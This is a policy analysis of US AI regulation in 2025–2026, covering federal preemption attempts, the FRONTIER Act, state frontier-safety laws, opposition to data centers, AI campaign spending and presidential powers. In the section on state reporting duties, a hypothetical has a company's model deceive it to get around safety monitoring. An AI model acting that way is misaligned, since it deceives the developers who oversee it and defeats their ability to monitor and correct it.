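House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter ban with Senator Ted Cruz, but then decided it didn't protect children and musicians well enough and helped lead the effort to remove it from the bill. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* also credits state lawmakers, attorneys general and consumer advocates for the removal. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

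Supporters tried again that fall to put preemption in the annual defense bill, but this attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in early December that the defense bill wasn't the best place for it. Democrats had objected, as had Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley and Governor DeSantis. Leaders left the provision out without a separate vote, so there is no count of how many members opposed it.

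Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list objectionable state laws and to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states with "onerous" ones. Democrats and some Republicans in Trump's MAGA movement opposed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

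ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states still introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans wrote some of them. The White House had said it wouldn't target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, which left legislators a lot of room to regulate.

The administration had more success with its February letter against Fiefia's safety bill in Utah. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the letter went to the Republican majority leader there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter needed no legal authority, but it would have had little effect in California. It didn't hurt Fiefia much, since he beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

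On March 20 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a minimally burdensome national standard. Congress didn't turn it into law, so it didn't override any state laws. EPIC called the framework "light on protection", while Schruers of CCIA praised its urgency.

Colorado is the strongest evidence for the litigation strategy, because it replaced its discrimination law while facing the suits from xAI and the Justice Department. According to EPIC, the version that Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14 removes many safety and testing requirements. But Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it and had called a special session in August 2025 to change it, so the suits were not the only reason for the change. Colorado also acted before any court ruled, so other states can't learn from its example whether their own laws would survive.

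Accounts of the federal role differ. Broadband Breakfast describes a Justice Department suit, while ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no sign that it would challenge a state AI law in court. Both accounts could be correct if the department joined xAI's case instead of filing its own.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the first of these proposals to combine preemption with detailed federal safety rules. It would have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said state frontier safety laws would be "federalized". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year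 preemption of state laws* (2026) that this would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum.

Two software industry groups backed the draft, but the AFL-CIO opposed the preemption clause. The chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft couldn't serve as a basis for productive dialogue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). More than 200 state lawmakers from both parties signed a letter against it. They feared that companies would use the clause in court to challenge laws it wasn't meant to cover, such as rules on AI models trained on copyrighted work, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*.

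On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement that would declare a law like Colorado's preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. But Congress hasn't written a regulatory scheme for AI. The commission enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and a judge would have to find that a state's AI rules conflict with that ban. EPIC told the commission in July that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

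### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills so that each could go to a committee that handles its subject. Most cleared the House Science Committee in July. The rules for frontier developers became a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. In September it was waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

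The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to follow a public safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit.

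The very largest companies, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would need a federally licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. An ordinary audit checks whether a company keeps its own promises, which could be weak, while the licensed organization would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

The Commerce secretary could also suspend a dangerous model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, then for renewable periods of 90 days. If this had been law in the earlier example of a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons, the secretary would have had clear authority to stop it. But the secretary works for the president, so the power is of little use when the White House has decided not to interfere.

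Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risk. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and pass general laws that don't target AI developers. Unlike the June draft, the section has no three-year limit.

The word "new" leaves open whether the clause applies to state laws already in force. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at existing frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. But a judge reading only the text could decide that "new" refers to obligations states create after the bill becomes law, and leave the older ones in force.

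If the sponsors' interpretation is right, California's duties would disappear before their federal replacements began. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers, however, would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have six months to set up a channel for incident reports.

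After the election, Trahan proposed changing the clause. Her outline, released on November 19, would keep state laws that protect people more than the bill does and override weaker ones, Broadband Breakfast reports. She has not yet released the full text. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

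All pending bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so she would have to introduce hers again. Democrats can pass it in the House, but it would need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Keith reports that none of the three speakers on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, although Schruers expected some movement.

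This history partly fits a pattern that Fu and Phillips-Robins found with earlier technologies. Congress tends to preempt state laws when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than one federal rule, and when supporters of regulation get a serious federal rule in exchange. The 2025 attempts offered supporters of regulation nothing in exchange and got little support from them. The FRONTIER Act offered them a lot, but the lawmakers who wrote it still disagree about whether the states may go further.

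### What the states require

Of the main state laws, those in California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, while Connecticut's is broader.

| Law | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
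| Illinois SB 315 | Adopt safety protocols, have an independent auditor check compliance | Passed; probably law |
| Connecticut SB 5 | A range of AI rules beyond frontier models | Signed in 2026 |

Illinois's bill passed almost unanimously and was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's decision in mid-June. A bill becomes law there after 60 days unless the governor vetoes it, and in September Saxena still listed Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws. In May, CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, warning of fragmented regulation, but he signed it.

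California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private organizations approved by the state certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have had a defense in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Certification was voluntary in that version, with the legal defense as the incentive.

### One company under three systems

The table covers a hypothetical company that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, took in $6 billion last year, and has spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years. It does business in all four states. The table assumes that every state law is in force, that the floor and the ceiling both use the FRONTIER Act's duties, and that the ceiling displaces existing state laws, as its sponsors intend.

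| Duty | No federal law | Federal floor | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Federal, plus stricter state terms | Federal only |
| Report critical incidents | New York in 72 hours, California in 15 days | Federal in 72 hours, or sooner if a state requires it | Federal in 72 hours |
| Have an auditor check compliance | Illinois | Federal, plus stricter state terms | Federal only |
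| Have a licensed organization judge the safeguards | Nobody requires it | Federal | Federal |
| Protect whistleblowers | California | California | Probably California |
| Publish a summary of training data | California | California | Probably California |
| Follow rules on using AI and protecting minors | State law | State law | State law |

The last three duties survive a ceiling because section 9 is narrow. California's training data law, AB 2013, deals mostly with matters other than catastrophic risk, so the FRONTIER Act would probably leave it in force, although the June draft would not have. Connecticut's SB 5 would be affected differently depending on whom each of its rules binds. Rules for employers that use AI would remain in force, but a rule requiring developers to report safety incidents to the state probably would not.

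For this company, the federal ceiling is stricter than current state laws in several ways. The company would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if someone stole its model, while California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. It would also have to ask an outsider whether its safeguards are adequate, which no state requires.

A ceiling would protect the company from future state laws. If Illinois later wanted to require audits twice a year, it could do so under a floor but not under a ceiling. The dispute over section 9 is therefore mostly about laws that states haven't written yet. Supporters of a floor expect new dangers and don't trust Congress to update the rules in time, while supporters of a ceiling think states will keep adding requirements.

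A federal floor is also difficult to apply, because someone has to decide whether the state or federal law protects people more. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours, but only from companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, while the federal law allows more time and covers smaller companies too. A court could compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and its choice would determine which of the state's rules survive.

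State officials would keep a role even under the ceiling. Attorneys general who sign up would receive incident reports and could sue for up to $1 million a day. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait until the federal one ends. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file its own suit and pursue it slowly.

Section 9 also doesn't clearly block a state law that lets a court halt a model after finding it dangerous, which is one of the powers that worry opponents of state regulation. It would stop California from requiring a certificate before a company releases a model, because that requirement falls under outside audits. A company could argue that the court-order law conflicts with the Commerce secretary's emergency powers, but it might lose.

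### Conflict or a common standard?

Several duties in the example overlap, but none contradict each other. Suppose the company learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that its model has deceived it to get around safety monitoring. It has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report this to New York and another 12 days to report it to California. It could send both states nearly the same document on Thursday. This takes some staff time, but the company doesn't have to break one state's law to follow another's.

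In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins looked for conflicting state rules on model development and found that conflicts were plausible but had not occurred. Most of the laws in the table are newer than that finding, so it can't settle whether state rules conflict in 2026. But later laws have mostly copied earlier ones. According to ABC News, Illinois built on parts of the California and New York laws. Utah's failed bill used California's 10^26 threshold and 15-day deadline for reports.

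The result is close to a common standard, though no single state sets it. A company that wants one policy for the whole country has to take its reporting deadline from New York, its audit from Illinois and its whistleblower rules from California. Each new law can add a requirement, and companies have no easy way to get one removed. Opponents of state regulation can reasonably object to this buildup, but the problem is more that the combined rules are strict than that they conflict.

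Colorado's broader law, by contrast, didn't become a national standard, since Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill and Texas passed a much narrower one. Schruers's example of contradictory duties is age verification, which comes from online safety. He also worries that states will define AI products differently. That could happen with chatbots and hiring software, where states have passed many more laws and copied each other less.

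Some of the industry's behavior also suggests that it wants more than uniform rules. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have replaced state frontier laws with one national system. Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising it, and CCIA wasn't one of them. This is weak evidence, since a group can support a bill without appearing in a press release. But if conflicting state rules were CCIA's main concern, it would probably have shown some enthusiasm for a bill that ended them.

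Better evidence on whether state laws conflict should be available after January 1, when New York's law takes effect alongside California's. The clearest conflict would be one where a developer can't obey both states, such as when one requires it to publish test results that the other requires it to keep secret. Such a conflict would greatly strengthen the case for Congress to act, because federal courts couldn't resolve it through conflict preemption, which applies only when a state law conflicts with a federal one.

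Companies' own documents would also be good evidence of whether state laws amount to a patchwork. If frontier developers publish one national safety framework and send every state the same incident reports, the states have in effect produced a common standard. If companies write versions that differ in substance, or withhold a model from New York and release it elsewhere, the patchwork is real. Regulators' interpretations would matter too, because two states can copy the same definition of an incident and then disagree about whether one has occurred.

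## Does public hostility limit AI companies?

State laws on frontier models mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. In the summer of 2026, the governors of New York and Texas went further and stopped some companies from building data centers. In November, voters in dozens of communities also voted to restrict data centers.

Public opposition has much less effect in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain keeps going although 60% of Americans disapprove of it. Dislike of AI limits companies only if people care enough to influence elections or officials, and the officials' response changes what companies build. There is plenty of evidence that Americans dislike AI data centers, but much less that this has slowed AI down.

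### What people dislike

Opposition to data centers rose quickly in 2026. Desjardins and Anderson of PBS NewsHour reported in August that it had risen from 49% in an Annenberg poll earlier in the year to 61% that summer. They didn't give the question wording or the sample, but other polls found similar levels. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* put opposition to data centers "in or near" voters' communities at 63%, up 21 points since Emerson last asked.

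Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) allows a comparison with other buildings. From June 11 to 14, the firm asked 1,012 likely voters whether they would support or oppose several kinds of facility "being built in your community" (margin of error: 3.7 points).

| Facility | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon distribution center | 68% | 24% |
| Chip factory | 49% | 35% |
| Data center for services such as search and video | 35% | 53% |
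| Nuclear power plant | 34% | 57% |
| Data center for AI | 27% | 62% |

Opposition to a data center is nine points higher when AI is mentioned, but most of these voters would also oppose one for video streaming. Their opposition is also fairly firm. After reading six arguments in favor of data centers, 58% still opposed one for AI.

Most of the reasons people give for opposing data centers have little to do with AI itself. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centers in their communities. In their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm, 15% noise and other damage to their quality of life, and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry. A company that recycled its water and generated its own power might therefore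 win over some opponents without changing its models.

But in September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The question didn't cover what else they would give up to get those rules, or whether they would vote for a candidate who promised them.

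### How much AI matters to voters

Polls differ widely on how much AI matters to voters. When Echelon Insights asked people to choose the biggest issue facing the country, 1% chose AI and another 3% named it second. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC's November exit poll, 23% of voters said data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% said they were a "major" factor.

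Both results can be true because the polls used different kinds of questions. Echelon's respondents had to pick one issue from a list of 16, whereas a voter in an exit poll can call several factors crucial. Pew Research Center asked registered voters about 16 issues for *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), and the results imply that the average voter considered about eight of them very important.

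| Poll | Who answered | What it measured | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | 1,012 likely voters | The single biggest issue facing the country | 1% |
| Pew, published October 8 | Registered voters | Issues "very important" to their midterm vote | 44% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Midterm voters | Whether it was a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |

AI ranked eleventh on Pew's list, well behind the economy at 84%. The issues also overlap, so an Ohio voter who blames data centers for her electricity bill could name the cost of living as the biggest issue in June, then call data centers a major factor in November. Between the two polls, New York and Texas paused construction and candidates ran ads about AI, which probably made it more important to voters.

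It isn't clear how much of the NBC result is about AI. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question as covering data centers, while Lau and colleagues say it covered AI and data centers. Someone worried about data centers' water use could have answered "crucial" without having an opinion on frontier models.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but this may not be independent confirmation. The polling firm SSRS supplied both networks' voter polls in 2025. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) reports that SSRS also surveyed tens of thousands of voters for several news organizations in 2026.

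### Did the backlash decide elections?

People can call an issue crucial and still vote for their usual party. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

In The Conversation's survey, 48% of people who opposed data centers planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This could mean that data centers are changing how people vote, but some voters may have first turned against Republicans over prices or the war in Iran and then adopted the Democrats' view of data centers.

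Other issues were clearly more important nationally. In a second exit poll analysis, CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump and blames Republican losses largely on the economy. Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump. Sondaj AP în ziua alegerilor* reports that about four in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy as the country's most important problem and three in ten named the state of democracy. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that describing the election as one about AI or data centers was "just wish-casting."

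Data centers may still have mattered in a few states. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after attacking him for supporting tax breaks for their developers. In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa made data centers a central issue and beat Governor Greg Abbott, even though he had paused new connections to the power grid three months earlier. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now leads an AI safety group, thought Abbott might have done better by acting sooner but probably would have lost anyway.

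Local ballot measures are a clearer test of public hostility because voters could reject data centers without choosing a party. Voters opposed data centers on 40 of 41 measures, 21 of which were in Ohio. The count includes one Kansas measure that banned a type of battery storage, and the places that held votes were probably more hostile than average. Even so, the measures passed in states as different as California and North Dakota.

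Elections for utility regulators, who approve electricity rates, also link public opinion closely to policy. In November 2025, Georgia Democrats unseated two Republicans on the state's utility commission after a campaign about rising bills, as AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms* (2025) reported.

### Divisions inside both parties

Trump remains enthusiastic about data centers and says any mayor or governor should want one for the jobs and tax revenue. Many other Republicans have become more cautious. The party's Senate campaign committee wrote a letter blaming the technology industry for its own "toxic brand." Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race, opposed a yearlong moratorium on data centers but later supported state AI regulation.

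Republican voters are split as well. In Pew's poll, 44% of them said they disliked leaders who support building data centers nearby, 14% liked them and 42% didn't mind either way. Among Democratic voters, 75% disliked them. A Republican leader who supports a local project therefore risks much less with their own party's voters than a Democrat does.

Democratic officials disagree mostly about how far to restrict data centers. Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a statewide moratorium in April, while Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed one in July. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and JB Pritzker of Illinois, who had welcomed data centers, became more critical as public opinion shifted. Clara Ence Morse, who studied candidates' websites for the *Washington Post*, told PBS that neither party had a settled position on AI yet. She found that Republicans tended to talk about beating China, while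 Democrats were more negative about AI in general.

### Party conflict in other countries

Parties outside the United States also clash over AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, given between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find 5,317 speeches connecting AI with work, and to record whether each speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker wanted. In a test on 538 speeches, the model agreed with a human coder 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was relevant.

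Parties divided along the usual left-right lines. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work, while roughly 80 to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties called it an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. Some speeches mentioned both. American speakers, all from the House of Representatives, leaned strongly toward opportunity, as did Canadians, Taiwanese and Germans.

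The American right may be more divided over AI than its counterparts abroad. Chueri and Törnberg found that radical-right parties mostly side with mainstream conservatives in promoting AI, whereas American populists such as Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley have broken with Trump over it. But the study covers only AI and work, and ends before New York and Texas paused data center construction, so it doesn't show whether other countries will have the same fight over data centers.

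The study also found that governing parties were friendlier to AI than opposition parties, after accounting for ideology, country and year. If this holds in the United States, a Democratic president might be less critical of AI than congressional Democrats are now. Mills's veto fits this pattern, but Hochul's moratorium doesn't.

In *AI 2027*, the White House responds to public anger with job training and unemployment insurance. But of the policy responses politicians have mentioned so far, 55% were promoting and investing in AI, 22% were regulating or restricting it, and 21% were training. Only 2% were compensation for workers, which includes unemployment insurance. Politicians may not enact what they talk about in speeches, but this gives some reason to expect that a backlash would lead to restrictions and not only to relief payments.

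### Campaign money

The AI industry and its critics tried to influence the midterms through two networks of political committees. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws, and Public First wants stricter regulation. The fundraising totals below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

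| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Major donors | Andreessen Horowitz's founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Both networks concentrated on primaries. They spent $50.7 million on them and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

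The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. The industry beat its main target despite being outspent, so spending alone doesn't explain the result.

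The victory also led to lost donations. Brockman canceled a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and in October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

Leading the Future did badly in the competitive general elections it entered. Its Republican committee and a linked group, Building the Future, spent a combined $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Graham lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. House candidates Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana also lost after the Republican committee spent more than $500,000 on them.

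Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, two of the state legislators best known for writing AI laws, to the House. Leading the Future also has many allies there, though some could prove unreliable. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

Industry money may be more useful for blocking bills than for winning elections. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A donor can therefore stop a bill by winning over 41 senators, even if AI remains unpopular.

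### The pauses in New York and Texas

Governors can respond to public opinion faster than Congress can. On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on new data centers that use at least 50 megawatts. It lasts until the state finishes new environmental standards, or at most a year. The state will stop issuing discretionary environmental permits for these data centers unless an application was already complete, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). State legislators had passed a stricter bill, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, but hadn't yet sent it to her.

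Abbott's August 3 directive could affect far more construction. It told the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center waiting to connect and to approve no more until the audits were finished. Developers must disclose their tax breaks, owners, water and power use, and plans for reducing noise and traffic. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the utility commission had earlier surveyed 377 data center firms about water and power and received only 28 answers.

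The pause doesn't apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, including El Paso, and may not apply to projects that generate all their own power on site (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026).

Critics in both parties doubted that the directive would accomplish much. Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called it "all hat and no cattle." The advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down the automatic system that granted them. Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on construction, so the restrictions could become much tighter after she takes office.

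Scripps News has reported arrests and threats in some community debates over data centers. These reports don't establish that violence has stopped any projects.

### Canceled, moved or delayed?

The 474 gigawatts that large power users have requested from ERCOT is a poor measure of what Texas has lost by pausing data center grid connections. About 90% of that power is for data centers. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that the state's record demand is 91 gigawatts, so data centers alone have requested almost five times as much power as Texas has ever used at once. Developers couldn't have built most of this soon even without the pause.

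New York's moratorium halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Tom's Hardware calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77% from the previous year. The halted projects would amount to about 1.4% of that. Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July that Amazon and Alphabet had raised their spending plans further.

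However, the companies' budgets would not yet show the full effect. They include chips and buildings in other countries, and much of the money goes to projects that began before the backlash grew. Spending in 2026 could reach a record even if opposition is blocking the sites that companies would need in 2028.

Both state orders delay projects without canceling them, and some developers will wait. Digital Realty, which operates data centers, told Reuters that New York's moratorium would probably push investment to other states. A developer in Texas could move to El Paso or build its own power plant. To learn whether the backlash has reduced total planned capacity, researchers would have to track each company's plans across the country, because a project withdrawn from New York might move to Virginia.

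### Location and price, or pace?

So far, public hostility has probably had more effect on where companies build and what they pay than on how fast they develop AI. Hochul wants to repeal tax exemptions for large data centers and make their owners pay more for electricity or supply their own. Abbott asked regulators to make data centers pay for the electrical infrastructure they need. Measures like these make each project more expensive, but a company with enough money can still build.

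Large enough price increases can slow AI down. Suppose the four companies' spending grows by 77% and the backlash raises the cost of each unit of computing power by 5%. The amount they can buy then grows by 69% instead of 77%. The loss is real but smaller than the effect of an ordinary change in their budgets. If costs rose by 50%, growth would fall to 18%, and the companies would almost certainly have to delay some models or serve fewer customers.

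The structure of American government also helps companies get around local opposition. A new federal law can be blocked at several points, but a company can build a large training center if just one state and community are willing and the state has enough electricity. Opponents therefore have to win almost everywhere to slow the training of frontier models. They have more leverage over the data centers that serve users, because companies need many of these and want some near large cities.

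Texas is the most important exception because so much construction is planned there. If Hinojosa imposes a lasting moratorium and other large states follow, companies could run short of sites with enough electricity. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium, which would block companies' remaining options inside the country, but Trump could veto it.

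None of these restrictions control what a company does with the computing power it already has. If Congress responds to hostile voters by passing safety rules, the backlash could change how companies develop AI even if it never reduces the number of data centers.

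## Can courts and elections restrain a president on AI?

Congress can pass new AI rules only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A president can pressure AI companies much sooner, because earlier Congresses gave him broad powers over defense production, foreign trade and federal contracts. If he misuses them, a company can sue, and voters can choose a different president in November 2028.

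Courts and elections both take time. If AI advances slowly, a ruling after seven months or an election after two years can still undo most of the damage. If AI advances as fast as it does in *AI 2027*, either could come too late.

### Powers that need no new law

A president has five main ways to act on AI companies under existing law:

- **Defense production.** The Defense Production Act lets him require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. He can also demand information from an industry. In 2023 Joe Biden used this power to make AI developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests.
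- **Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, such as a Chinese company renting computing power in Texas.
- **Procurement.** Federal agencies buy a lot of AI, and can stop buying from a company or exclude it from sensitive systems.
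- **Export licensing.** The Commerce Department can require a license to sell chips or software abroad. Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so companies have few ways to challenge them.
- **Control of agencies.** He can direct agency heads and fire those who refuse, which gives him influence over investigations, enforcement and technical standards.

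The government has hardly tested the Defense Production Act against an AI company that resists. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he might use the act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions on surveillance and weapons, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He chose a different penalty, so no judge had to decide whether the act allows such an order. Anthropic could have argued that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude, and the government could have replied that the restrictions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

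The act is also a weaker tool for taking data centers from their owners than *AI 2027* suggests. The original 1950 law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. The president can still "allocate" services and facilities, so he might order a data center to serve OpenBrain first while its owner keeps it.

### Jackson's three categories

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do this. Lawyers still use Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions by their relationship to the wishes of Congress:

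1. If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, he is in a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on the circumstances.
3. If Congress has rejected it, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him the power and keeps Congress from limiting it.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had passed other procedures for dealing with strikes.

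Each of the five powers over AI companies can fall into more than one category, depending on its use.

| Power | Use that Congress has authorized | Use on weaker ground |
|---|---|---|
| Defense production | Putting a military order first | Taking ownership of a data center (third category) |
| Emergency economic powers | Blocking a foreign customer | Stopping a training run that involves only Americans (second or third) |
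| Procurement | Choosing another vendor | Banning contractors from all business with a company (third) |
| Export licensing | Refusing a license | Charging a fee to apply for one (third) |
| Control of agencies | Directing the Commerce Department | Firing a commissioner whom Congress has protected (third, but the Supreme Court now allows it) |

An order pausing all frontier AI training would probably fall in the second category, since no statute grants or denies the president that power. The FRONTIER Act would move an order to suspend a dangerous model into the first category. If Congress voted the bill down, companies could argue that it had rejected the power, although judges are wary of reading much into failed bills.

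### Tariffs and claims of emergency

Rozenshtein argues that courts defer "almost automatically" when a president invokes national security and an emergency together. He cites rulings that upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports and the internment of Japanese Americans. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision on tariffs is evidence against his claim.

Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act doesn't authorize tariffs. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the power to "regulate" imports doesn't necessarily include the power to tax them. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts also wanted courts to be skeptical when a president cites an emergency to take over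 Congress's powers, but only some of the majority joined him on that point.

The ruling leaves IEEPA's other powers intact. A president could still use the act to cut off a foreign customer's access to American computing power, but not to tax that access. If he claimed the act let him run a domestic AI company during a cyberattack, a judge could cite *Learning Resources* for the principle that an emergency doesn't add powers the statute leaves out.

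### Firing the heads of agencies

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because she didn't fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to fire commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the firing was lawful (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The ruling was a rare presidential victory in Jackson's third category.

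The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling now lets the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Federal Reserve kept its protection in a separate case, *Trump v. Cook*. Two days after *Slaughter*, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on its policy statement against state AI laws. The commission normally has five members, two of them from the opposition party.

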